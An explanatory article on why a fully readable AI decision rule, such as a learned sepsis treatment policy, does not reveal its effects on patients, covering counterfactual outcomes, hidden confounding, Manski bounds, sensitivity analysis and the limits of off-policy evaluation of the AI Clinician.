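# Inspectable AI decisions whose consequences cannot be verified

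## What is the difference between inspecting a decision and verifying its consequences?

An AI system's decision is inspectable when a person can read and follow the full rule or reasoning behind it. For example, a rule for treating intensive care patients might be to give drug D if blood pressure is below X and lactate is above Y. A doctor can understand this in seconds. Verifying the rule's consequences requires evidence of what will happen to patients who get D under the rule, and of what would have happened to them without it. An overseer, the person or group that has to approve or reject what an AI system proposes, can have the complete rule but none of this evidence.

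The example simplifies the rules for treating sepsis that researchers have tried to learn from hospital records. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, as *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) explains. Drug D would be a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), many sepsis patients do not have low blood pressure and so do not need one. The system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses twenty variables in four-hour blocks, including mean blood pressure and lactate, and sorts vasopressor and fluid doses into five levels each.

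The text of such a rule fully specifies what it does, so anyone can work out from a pair of readings whether the patient gets D. Explaining why the system follows the rule requires knowing the data and training goal that produced it, and which measurements actually determine its decisions. The effect on patients if a hospital adopts the rule depends on how their bodies respond, which the rule does not describe.

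Inspecting a policy's decisions can reveal problems that verifying their consequences does not. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a treatment policy in a simulated intensive care unit built from about 17,000 patient records, and the policy reached the highest survival probability possible in that simulation. Gross then removed individual inputs and measured how the policy's choices changed. The policy relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was developing, which could not be seen from the survival probability. Gross suspects that the policy tends to extend earlier dosing, which could fail on patients unlike those in the data.

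### The basic terms

A policy is a rule, readable or not, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the sepsis example from *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), the observations form a history of vital signs and laboratory tests, the actions are treatments such as antibiotics, fluids and ventilation, and the policy picks an action at every decision point. The outcome is what then happens to the patient, such as survival to the end of the hospital stay. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the same patient had received a different treatment.

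Interpretability covers methods for finding out what a model computes internally and why it acts as it does. People need these methods to understand a neural network, but they can understand a short decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests ending in an action, just by reading it.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification, given a model of its surroundings. Gross illustrates this dependence on the model with a toy example. A patient starts in state 0. One treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. The other leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The survival probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the patient starts with the first treatment and 0.4 ×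 0.8 = 0.32 with the second. A model checker, a program that computes such figures exactly, can do the same for hundreds of states and prove that a policy keeps the survival probability above some threshold. It cannot check whether real patients move between the states with those probabilities. In Gross's full sepsis model, the probabilities are estimated from hospital records, and any error in them carries over to the proved result.

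### Why nobody observes the outcome of the action not taken

Suppose a patient receives D and lives. To credit D, one would have to know that the same patient, at the same hour, would have died without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a framework that Holland traces to the statistician Donald Rubin's work of 1974, each patient u has two potential outcomes, Y(u, t) under the treatment and Y(u, c) under the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference:

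Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Only one of the two outcomes in the definition is ever observed. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody learns this. The definition also makes every effect relative to an alternative, so "D saves lives" is incomplete unless it specifies whether drug D is being compared with no drug, a lower dose or a different drug.

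Holland's "scientific solution" to this problem is to assume that conditions are stable enough for an earlier measurement to replace the missing one. In Holland's example, a person who flicks a light switch feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but would lose that confidence if the light had been going on and off by itself. The assumption works well for laboratory equipment but not for septic patients, because their condition changes by the hour and those who die cannot be given the other treatment.

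Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single case and settles for an average. Write E for the average over a population and T for the average causal effect:

T = E[Y(u, t)] − E[Y(u, c)]

The formula helps because its two averages can come from different people. Suppose a coin toss for each of 1,000 patients decides who receives D, and 500 end up in each group. The toss is unrelated to how ill the patients are or to any other trait, measured or not, so apart from chance the groups should differ only in treatment. If 300 patients survive with D and 275 without it, the best estimate of T is a gain of five percentage points. This doesn't show which patients D saved. It could have saved five in every hundred and harmed nobody, or saved fifteen and killed ten.

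Doctors choose treatments for reasons that often also affect how the patient would fare regardless of treatment. A factor that influenced both the past decision and its outcome is called a confounder. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so an analysis that ignored severity would make the fluids look harmful. Analysts can adjust for severity only if somebody recorded it; otherwise the comparison stays distorted. Sequences of decisions make this harder. Three yes-or-no choices, over ventilation, sedation and vasopressors, allow eight courses of treatment, and each patient's history shows only one.

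### Four combinations

Whether people can read a decision and whether they can verify it are separate matters, and there are examples of every combination.

| | Verifiable when approval is due | Not verifiable when approval is due |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectable** | A small decision tree run in a simulator | A readable sepsis rule |
| **Not inspectable** | The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A frontier model's advice on a long-term policy |

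In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained neural networks on control tasks and distilled them into decision trees. In cart-pole, the task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, a tree with a single test and two possible actions earned a perfect score. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up for the first ten time steps. The proof used a linear approximation of the physics, which Bastani and colleagues consider good while the pole is close to upright.

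The decision tree for a toy version of the video game Pong had 31 nodes, few enough to print on a page, and played perfectly in trials. But the solver found a case, with the ball starting near the edge of the screen, in which the paddle oscillates and may miss. Bastani and colleagues examined that failure, added a node to the tree, and proved that the repaired version never loses. They could prove this because they had written the toy game and knew exactly how the ball moves.

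The researchers had no model of the real Atari Pong's dynamics. Their 769-node tree for that game also scored perfectly, but without such a model they could not verify that it plays correctly. They could check only its robustness, meaning how far the input can shift before the tree changes its move. Robustness depends on the tree alone, but winning also depends on the game, and making the tree easier to read does not supply the missing information about the game.

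The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the contrasting case. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and it came without an explanatory paper. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called it almost unreadable by humans. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still certified it as correct the next day.

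That certainty rests on Lean's kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. Volunteers ran the proof through the kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, also passed. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

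People did have to read the theorem's statement closely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post for non-specialists, gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement is the one intended. Here the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. After that, there was no need to wait for further evidence, because the theorem is about numbers as Mathlib defines them and makes no claim about the outside world.

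A sepsis treatment rule can be as easy to read as the cart-pole tree, but there is no trustworthy simulator to test it in. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) applied decision trees to the records of 11,482 people with sepsis to find the treatments doctors most often gave to similar patients, then turned those choices into policies. The policies are interpretable by design, but Matsson and colleagues say they cannot guarantee an improvement on current practice and that unrecorded confounders may remain.

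When a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, gives advice on long-term policy, people can neither inspect the decision nor count on verifying its consequences. The model can give reasons for its recommendation, but a neural network far too large to read produced both. The policy's results come late, if at all. The research group Ought lists AI policy and forecasts over decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines, among the tasks for which gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

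### Three senses of "cannot verify"

Holland points out that nobody can ever verify the effect of a decision on a single patient by observation. This limit applies to aspirin as much as to an AI system's recommendation. But an overseer who approves a policy for thousands of patients can usually work with an average effect.

Even the average may be impossible to estimate from the available data. The records may omit a confounder or include very few people who received the treatment the new rule recommends. A randomised trial or better record-keeping can solve these problems if someone funds it and, for a trial, if it is ethical to assign treatments at random.

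Timing is another obstacle to verification, because evidence may arrive too late to help the person who must approve the decision. A clinician working in four-hour blocks has to choose a dose now, and a government may have to settle a policy this year when its effects will take thirty years to appear.

For an overseer, a decision is unverifiable when the evidence is not available at the time of approval, even if it could exist later. A decision's place in the grid can therefore change. A sepsis rule would move to the verifiable column once results from a sound trial of it were available, even though the rule itself was unchanged.

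### The thesis and the case against it

If how well supported the rule is can change that much while its text stays the same, the missing evidence was not in the text. The thesis to test is that an overseer learns more about the rule and the system that follows it when a decision is made inspectable, but that inspectability alone provides no evidence of the rule's effects. That evidence has to come from a trial, comparable past cases or a model of the world that there are separate grounds to trust.

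An opposing view is that good reasoning is itself evidence of good results. Ought points out that engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and modules were well understood, even though there were no earlier James Webb telescopes whose results they could average. Programmers similarly trust an algorithm by reasoning about what each line does. Ought concludes that people should supervise AI systems by their process where they can. On that view, a sepsis rule deserves some confidence before any trial if each of its steps follows from sound physiology.

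Much depends on where the confidence in each step comes from. Engineers understood the telescope's modules because they had tested similar parts and materials, so they could apply those results to a new case. Clinicians treating sepsis have fewer such results to draw on. Gottesman and colleagues report that clinicians still vary widely in how they manage it and that ideal targets for resuscitation remain elusive, so a step such as "raise the blood pressure to X" is easy to follow but poorly supported.

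## Why does a fully readable rule leave its results undetermined?

A policy's value is the average result of following it. To calculate it exactly, one would list every history a patient could go through, meaning every possible sequence of conditions and treatments, and weight the outcome of each history by its probability. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a when the patient is in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the patient then moves to state s′. If R(h) is the reward, a number that people attach to the outcome of history h, the value is:

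V(π) = Σₕ [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …] × [P(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …] × R(h)

Anyone who can read the rule can fill in every π. The designers chose R, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. The P terms describe which patients arrive and how they respond to treatment, but Riachi and colleagues note that the response probabilities are generally unknown.

Most readable rules are deterministic, so each π is either 1 or 0. The rule then only determines which histories contribute to the sum, and every other probability in the sum depends on how the world behaves. In Gross's toy example, every number used to calculate the survival probability of 0.86 describes how the patient responds. If patients in the intermediate state survived with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same policy would have a survival probability of 0.44.

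### The same records in two worlds

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past patients whose recorded characteristics are identical. Clinicians gave 500 of them a drug, and 300 died. The other 500 did not get the drug, and 200 died. An AI system proposes the rule "withhold the drug" and gives an equally readable reason: 60% of patients died with the drug and 40% without it.

In world A, clinicians chose whom to treat as if at random, so the treated and untreated patients were equally ill. Without the drug, 40% of the treated patients would have died, the same share as in the untreated group. Withholding the drug from everyone would lead to 400 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 500 under current practice.

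In world B, clinicians noticed something that nobody recorded and gave the drug to the sickest patients, 90% of whom would have died without it. The rule would lead to 450 deaths among the patients who used to get the drug and 200 among the rest, or 650 in total. Unrecorded factors like this are common in hospitals, according to Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Clinicians act on how patients look and what they say, and little of that reaches the electronic record. An undiagnosed heart condition can also delay treatment for sepsis and make death more likely.

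| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| How clinicians chose whom to treat | As if at random | Sickest patients first |
| Deaths now | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths under the rule | 400 | 650 |
| What the drug did for the 500 who got it | Caused 100 deaths | Prevented 150 deaths |

The records, the rule, and the reasoning for the rule are the same in both worlds. A careful reader might fairly object that the reasoning ignores how clinicians chose their patients, but that would not show that the conclusion is false, because the conclusion is correct in world A.

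Importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation, also gives the same answer in both worlds. It weights each past case by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the clinicians' probability of taking it. The unknown P terms cancel out of this ratio if the records omit no confounder. Here the rule always withholds the drug and clinicians withheld it half the time, so each untreated patient counts twice and each treated patient not at all, which cuts the effective sample size to 500. The estimate is 2 × 200 = 400 deaths, which is right in world A and 250 too low in world B.

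### What the records establish without assumptions

An overseer who does not know how clinicians chose whom to treat can still set limits on the number of deaths under the rule. The 500 patients who went without the drug would also have gone without it under the rule, so the 200 deaths among them would still have happened. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have died without the drug. It could be none, all, or any number in between, so the rule would lead to between 200 and 700 deaths.

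The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of hospital mortality, gives them in a form that fits the example. Let Y(0) be 1 if a patient would die without the drug and 0 otherwise, p₁ the share of patients who got the drug, p₀ the share who did not, and μ₀ the death rate among those who did not. Then:

μ₀p₀ ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ μ₀p₀ + p₁

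The lower bound is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the upper bound is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The distance between them is p₁, the share of patients for whom the rule departs from practice. If clinicians had withheld the drug from 900 patients and 360 of them had died, the range would be only 360 to 460 deaths. Records are therefore less informative about a rule the more it departs from what clinicians already do.

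This becomes a serious limitation when a rule covers several decisions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that the width of the bounds, as a fraction of the widest possible range, is one minus the probability that clinicians followed the whole planned sequence. If clinicians agree with a plan 80% of the time at each of five decisions, they will follow it to the end in about 33% of cases, so the bounds will cover about 67% of the possible range.

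Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. Cornish and colleagues prove that, without added assumptions, even an infinitely large dataset would not determine what happens under a course of action that some patients did not receive. They also prove that some possible world always fits the data exactly and produces the worst case. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this an identification problem and distinguishes it from the imprecision of small samples. With ten million patients in the same proportions, the hospital would know the bounds very precisely, but they would still be 20% and 70%.

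Whether the rule helps depends on an unknown quantity, q, the share of treated patients who would have died without the drug. The rule leads to 200 + 500q deaths, and current practice leads to 500, so the rule helps only if q is below 60%, the death rate of the treated patients with the drug. The untreated patients don't affect the comparison because the rule changes nothing for them. In world A, q is 40%, and in world B it is 90%.

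Since q could be anything from 0 to 100%, the rule could save up to 300 lives per 1,000 patients or cause up to 200 more deaths. *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008), a set of lecture notes, uses the same arithmetic to find limits on the average effect of a treatment compared with no treatment. Without data, that effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points. Data halves this range, but the narrower range always includes zero, so without further assumptions it does not show whether the treatment does good or harm.

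### What a trial would find

Suppose the hospital now assigns 1,000 new patients at random, 500 to the rule and 500 to usual care. About 250 patients would die under usual care in either world. Under the rule, about 200 would die in world A and 325 in world B. Chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 15 deaths, so it would be unlikely to hide the 50 fewer deaths in world A or the 75 additional deaths in world B.

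Random assignment works here as the coin toss did in the earlier example. Manski notes that this holds only if patients comply with their assignment and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The result also applies only to the population the hospital drew its patients from.

An overseer who has to act before any trial could use the bounds to limit the damage. Manski favours the minimax-regret criterion, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the example, adopting the rule for everyone risks 200 extra deaths, while keeping current practice risks failing to prevent 300. Applying the rule to a randomly chosen 60% of patients would limit either loss to 120. A random split would also provide the comparison that the old records lack.

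### How much hidden confounding would reverse the conclusion?

The estimate is 400 deaths if we assume that clinicians chose treatment at random, and anywhere from 200 to 700 if we assume nothing. Sensitivity analysis tests assumptions between these two extremes. Researchers set a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced treatment, calculate how far the result could move, and raise the limit until the conclusion no longer holds.

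Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number Γ (gamma), extending a model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. For two patients with the same record who differ in something nobody wrote down, Γ is the largest allowed ratio between their odds of getting the drug. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor made no difference to treatment. If one patient had a 60% chance of getting the drug and the other a 40% chance, their odds were 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25.

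In the example, 2.25 is also the break-even point, where the rule's apparent gain of 100 lives disappears. At that point, 300 of the 500 treated patients would have died without the drug, along with the 200 untreated patients who did die. Clinicians would therefore have treated 60% of the 500 patients who were going to die without the drug (300) and 40% of the 500 who were going to live (200). This is only a moderate tendency to treat sicker patients. World B requires a much stronger one, with clinicians treating 69% of the patients who would otherwise die and 14% of those who would otherwise live.

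| Largest allowed Γ | Deaths per 1,000 under the rule (500 now) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 354 to 450 |
| 2.25 | 314 to 500 |
| 4 | 271 to 564 |
| 13.5 (enough for world B) | 224 to 650 |
| No limit | 200 to 700 |

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, advises readers to trust an estimate if its range is narrow and to collect more data if the range is wide. That advice depends on choosing a large enough Γ. With Γ at 1.5, the range in the table looks reassuring and lies entirely below 500, but the true figure in world B is 650.

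The right value of Γ cannot be worked out from the records, because they are identical in world A, where Γ is 1, and world B, where it is 13.5. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with expert knowledge, for example by consulting the doctors who made the decisions. Values from different studies are also hard to compare, because they can be on different scales. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model that compares each patient's odds of treatment with the overall odds for everyone who has the same record. On that scale, the rule breaks even at 1.5 instead of 2.25, and world B needs 6 instead of 13.5.

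Hess and colleagues use their model to choose a policy as well as to test one. For a single decision with any number of treatments, they derive the tightest possible limit on how badly a policy could do at a given Γ, then search for the policy whose worst case is least bad. They can also compare a candidate policy with the standard of care. If the candidate does better even in the worst case, it is very likely to be an improvement, provided that Γ is large enough and there is enough data.

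In simulated data with weak confounding, standard methods did slightly better than this cautious approach. As the confounding grew, the standard methods' advantage over random treatment almost disappeared. With Γ at 8, the improvement over random treatment was 0.07 points on the simulation's outcome scale for a standard method and 0.66 points for the method of Hess and colleagues.

The researchers also tested their method on the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create a hidden confounder, they dropped 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method produced the best treatment policy of those compared, and it did best with Γ set to 24. They could establish this only because the original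 trial was randomised, so they could estimate each policy's true value without bias. A hospital with only the altered records could not have discovered that 24 was a good setting.

### Several decisions in a row

Hidden confounding does more damage when a policy makes several decisions, because a small bias at each step compounds. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether each patient does well, and at every step the patients who will do well are more likely to get the treatment. With Γ at 2, their chance is about 59%, compared with 41% for the others.

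Among patients who got the treatment every time, the ratio of good to bad outcomes is Γ^(T/2), where T is the number of decisions. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, the ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1. About 97% of the patients who always got the treatment did well, compared with 3% of those who never got it. An evaluator working from these records would conclude that a useless treatment was highly effective, and more data would only increase the evaluator's confidence. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden factors affect every decision, critics can almost always question an off-policy evaluation.

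They obtain more useful results by assuming that a hidden factor affects only one decision. In sepsis, they argue, this could be the choice of whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when staff know things that are not in the patient's record. Afterwards, staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They tested this in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, comparing a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that does not. The antibiotic policy really was better in the simulator.

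Namkoong and colleagues generated records with a true Γ of 5, and their method continued to favour antibiotics until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. A cruder method, which scales each weighted outcome up or down by Γ, gave bounds too loose to separate the policies once the assumed Γ reached 1.75.

The method of Namkoong and colleagues can also cast doubt on a false conclusion. In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, clinicians chose which children would switch to a speech device partly on unrecorded impressions of who would benefit. Standard evaluation favoured switching slow responders, although starting with the device worked better in that version of the simulation. With Γ set to 2, the method showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage of switching.

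Both tests took place in simulators, where the researchers had made the assumption of a single confounded decision true by design. Later work allows hidden factors at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that gives the tightest possible bounds for long sequences, but the method requires a "memoryless" confounder, one that does not carry over from one decision to the next. It would therefore not cover the undiagnosed heart condition, which affects the patient throughout the stay.

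### Can a knowledgeable reader close the gap?

A doctor who reads "withhold the drug" knows much more than the rule contains. The doctor may know how the drug acts on the body, and may have watched colleagues reserve it for patients who looked close to death. With that knowledge, the doctor could rightly reject the rule in world B without waiting for a trial. The objection is correct that causal knowledge can close the gap, and even quite general knowledge can narrow it:

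| What the overseer assumes | Deaths under the rule (500 now) | Does the rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 to 700 | Unknown |
| Clinicians chose as if at random | 400 | Yes |
| Treated patients were at least as ill as the others | 400 to 700 | Unknown |
| Treated patients were no more ill than the others | 200 to 400 | Yes |
| The drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it | 500 to 700 | No |

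"Ill" here means likely to die without the drug. A standard assumption is that a treatment never harms anyone. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives this as an example of outside knowledge that makes bounds more useful. If this assumption holds, the 300 patients who died with the drug would also have died without it, so the rule cannot bring deaths below 500.

Each row of the table concerns the same rule, and the verdict changes only with the overseer's beliefs about the drug or the clinicians. If a code replaced the drug's name, the doctor could still follow the rule perfectly but could no longer judge it. And if an unreadable neural network recommended withholding the named drug from the same patients, the doctor would be just as able to object as with the readable rule. Reading a longer rule does help the doctor find the cases where it departs from practice, and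 so where medical knowledge is needed, but that knowledge has to come from outside the rule.

Knowledgeable readers can also disagree, as in the real case studied in *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998). The study covered 13,197 young offenders in Utah, 11% of whom judges had sent to residential treatment. Tabarrok reports that 77% of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others. Without assumptions, the effect of residential treatment could be anything from a fall of 56 percentage points in reoffending to a rise of 44.

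Manski and Nagin then tried two accounts of how judges had decided. In the first, judges chose whichever sentence was more likely to prevent each offender from reoffending. In the second, judges sent the worst offenders to residential treatment whether or not it was more likely to prevent reoffending. Manski and Nagin also assumed that the court district affected which sentence an offender got but not how well the sentence worked.

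Under the first account, residential treatment raised reoffending by 2 to 6 points among offenders with two or more earlier referrals. Under the second, it lowered reoffending by 11 to 62 points. Both accounts are plausible, and each gives a definite answer from the same data. Tabarrok observes that the conclusions depend much more on the assumptions about judges than on the data. An overseer could read all of a sentencing rule based on either account without learning which account was true.

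Manski calls the general trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. This would let an overseer distinguish what the records support from what depends on the analyst's assumptions.

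Recent methods that produce a single figure still depend on added assumptions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) deals with records that sometimes lack even the outcome of the treatment given, for instance because patients whose symptoms are getting worse skip their questionnaires. Its method infers the missing outcomes from each patient's next recorded condition. This requires assuming, among other things, that for patients with the same outcome, treatment and earlier condition, the next condition is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded.

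Cornish and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume there is no hidden confounding in a randomised trial, or in a physical or engineering system where the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next. Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong game was such a system. Cornish and colleagues say the assumption rarely holds for typical records of processes that involve chance, such as hospital care.

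Overseers can at least test causal knowledge once someone has written it as a simulator. Cornish and colleagues did this with the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source model of the human body, using the records of 11,677 sepsis patients. They checked whether its predictions fell outside bounds that hold however strong the hidden confounding is. In 1,442 checks, they found failures involving ten physiological quantities. For example, Pulse consistently predicted too little chloride and too much sodium in the blood.

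These tests can show that a simulator is wrong but not that it is right. In the drug example, the hospital could reject a simulator that predicted 150 deaths under the rule, because 200 of the untreated patients died. Simulators that predicted 400 and 650 deaths would both pass.

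## What happened when AI treatment rules for sepsis had to be evaluated?

Much of the research on learned sepsis treatment builds on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value, on average, than those of human clinicians. They also called its advice "clinically interpretable".

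The researchers began with 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, from the public MIMIC-III database. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the readings into 750 groups of similar patient states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which made 25 possible actions. The researchers estimated the P terms in the value formula by counting how often patients moved from one group to another after each action. An algorithm then found which action maximised expected survival at 90 days for each group.

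The researchers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. Their records show vasopressors stopping shortly before death, but the doctors were no longer trying to prolong life, so the algorithm would have learned spurious associations from these cases. The researchers needed medical knowledge to know to look for them.

The finished policy is in effect a table with 750 rows, so anyone can look up what it recommends. To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers trained a second model to predict when the policy would give each drug, and concluded that the policy relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that this analysis does not explain the advice for an individual patient.

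The team built 500 versions of the policy from different groupings of the patients and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the policy scored 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. No doctor had yet treated a patient on its advice, so all these figures were estimates from records of past treatment.

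### What a closer look at the data found

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how far anyone can trust such estimates. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. The study used data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, again with four-hour steps and 25 possible actions.

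The policies the algorithm produced tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no comparable patients who went untreated, so the data held no evidence that withholding treatment was harmful. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never try in these cases, above treatments with known poor results. The AI Clinician's designers had guarded against this by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times.

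In another experiment, the algorithm could decide only when to intubate patients (put them on a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options, the excess disappeared.

The recommendations also depended on chance. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with an algorithm that starts from a random point, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times. On average, 26% of the treatment choices agreed with those of the first run. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor could read any one of these policies in full without learning that a rerun would change about three-quarters of its advice.

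A further problem appeared when the researchers estimated a policy's value from a model of how patients respond, built from the same records. Survival earned +100 and death −100, and the reward shrank by 5% for every four-hour interval before it arrived. With an average stay of 13 intervals and a mortality rate m, the value is roughly:

V ≈ 0.95¹³ × [100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m]

At the actual mortality of 21%, this gives about 30, which matches the estimates for the doctors' own policy. If nobody died, it would give about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care much sooner. This estimate varied little across random splits of the data, so a narrow spread of results did not rule out a large error.

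The study also undermined an intuitive argument for learned policies, that patients do best when their doctors happen to agree with the AI. Plotting mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended dose usually gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same curves for a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats patients. Those curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

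This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels are also tiny compared with the largest recorded doses, so almost any policy's recommendations sit close to zero on the graph. The AI Clinician's doses were divided in the same way, so the finding that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations is weak evidence that following them would save lives.

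### Why matching patients run out

Importance sampling reweights past patients, so it doesn't need a model of how patients respond. In the drug example with two possible worlds, there was one decision per patient, and half the patients still counted. But a stay in intensive care involves many decisions, and the method multiplies their weights together.

With π for the new policy, as before, and β for the clinicians' policy, which analysts estimate from how often clinicians chose each action for similar patients, each patient's weight is:

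w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The estimated value is the average of w × R(h) over all N patients:

V ≈ (1/N) × Σ w × R(h)

Suppose a patient's record contains three decisions, and clinicians chose the recorded actions for such patients 50%, 25% and 50% of the time. If the new policy would have made all three choices with certainty, the ratios are 2, 4 and 2, which multiply to give the patient a weight of 16. If the policy would have chosen differently even once, the ratio for that decision is zero. The weight is then zero too, and the patient's outcome contributes nothing to the estimate, however similar the rest of the treatment was.

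The test data in the 2018 study covered 3,855 patients. The table shows how many of them would match a policy over 13 decisions, assuming that agreement at one decision is unrelated to agreement at the next.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match throughout | Number out of 3,855 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 1% | 37 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 212 |
| 90% | 25% | 980 |

In the real data, the effective sample size for the learned policy averaged 25. Gottesman and colleagues also tried the most favourable case they could construct, a policy that always takes the action doctors most often took in each state. Even then only 167 patients matched, because individual doctors often depart from the most common choice.

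The patients who do match are mostly those with short stays. If each decision had a 70% chance of matching the policy, 24% of patients with four decisions would match on all of them, compared with 1% of patients with 13. In the study, patients who matched the learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. An overseer who hears that a policy "was tested on 3,855 patients" would have no reason to suspect that the result came from about two dozen people who left intensive care, alive or dead, within a day.

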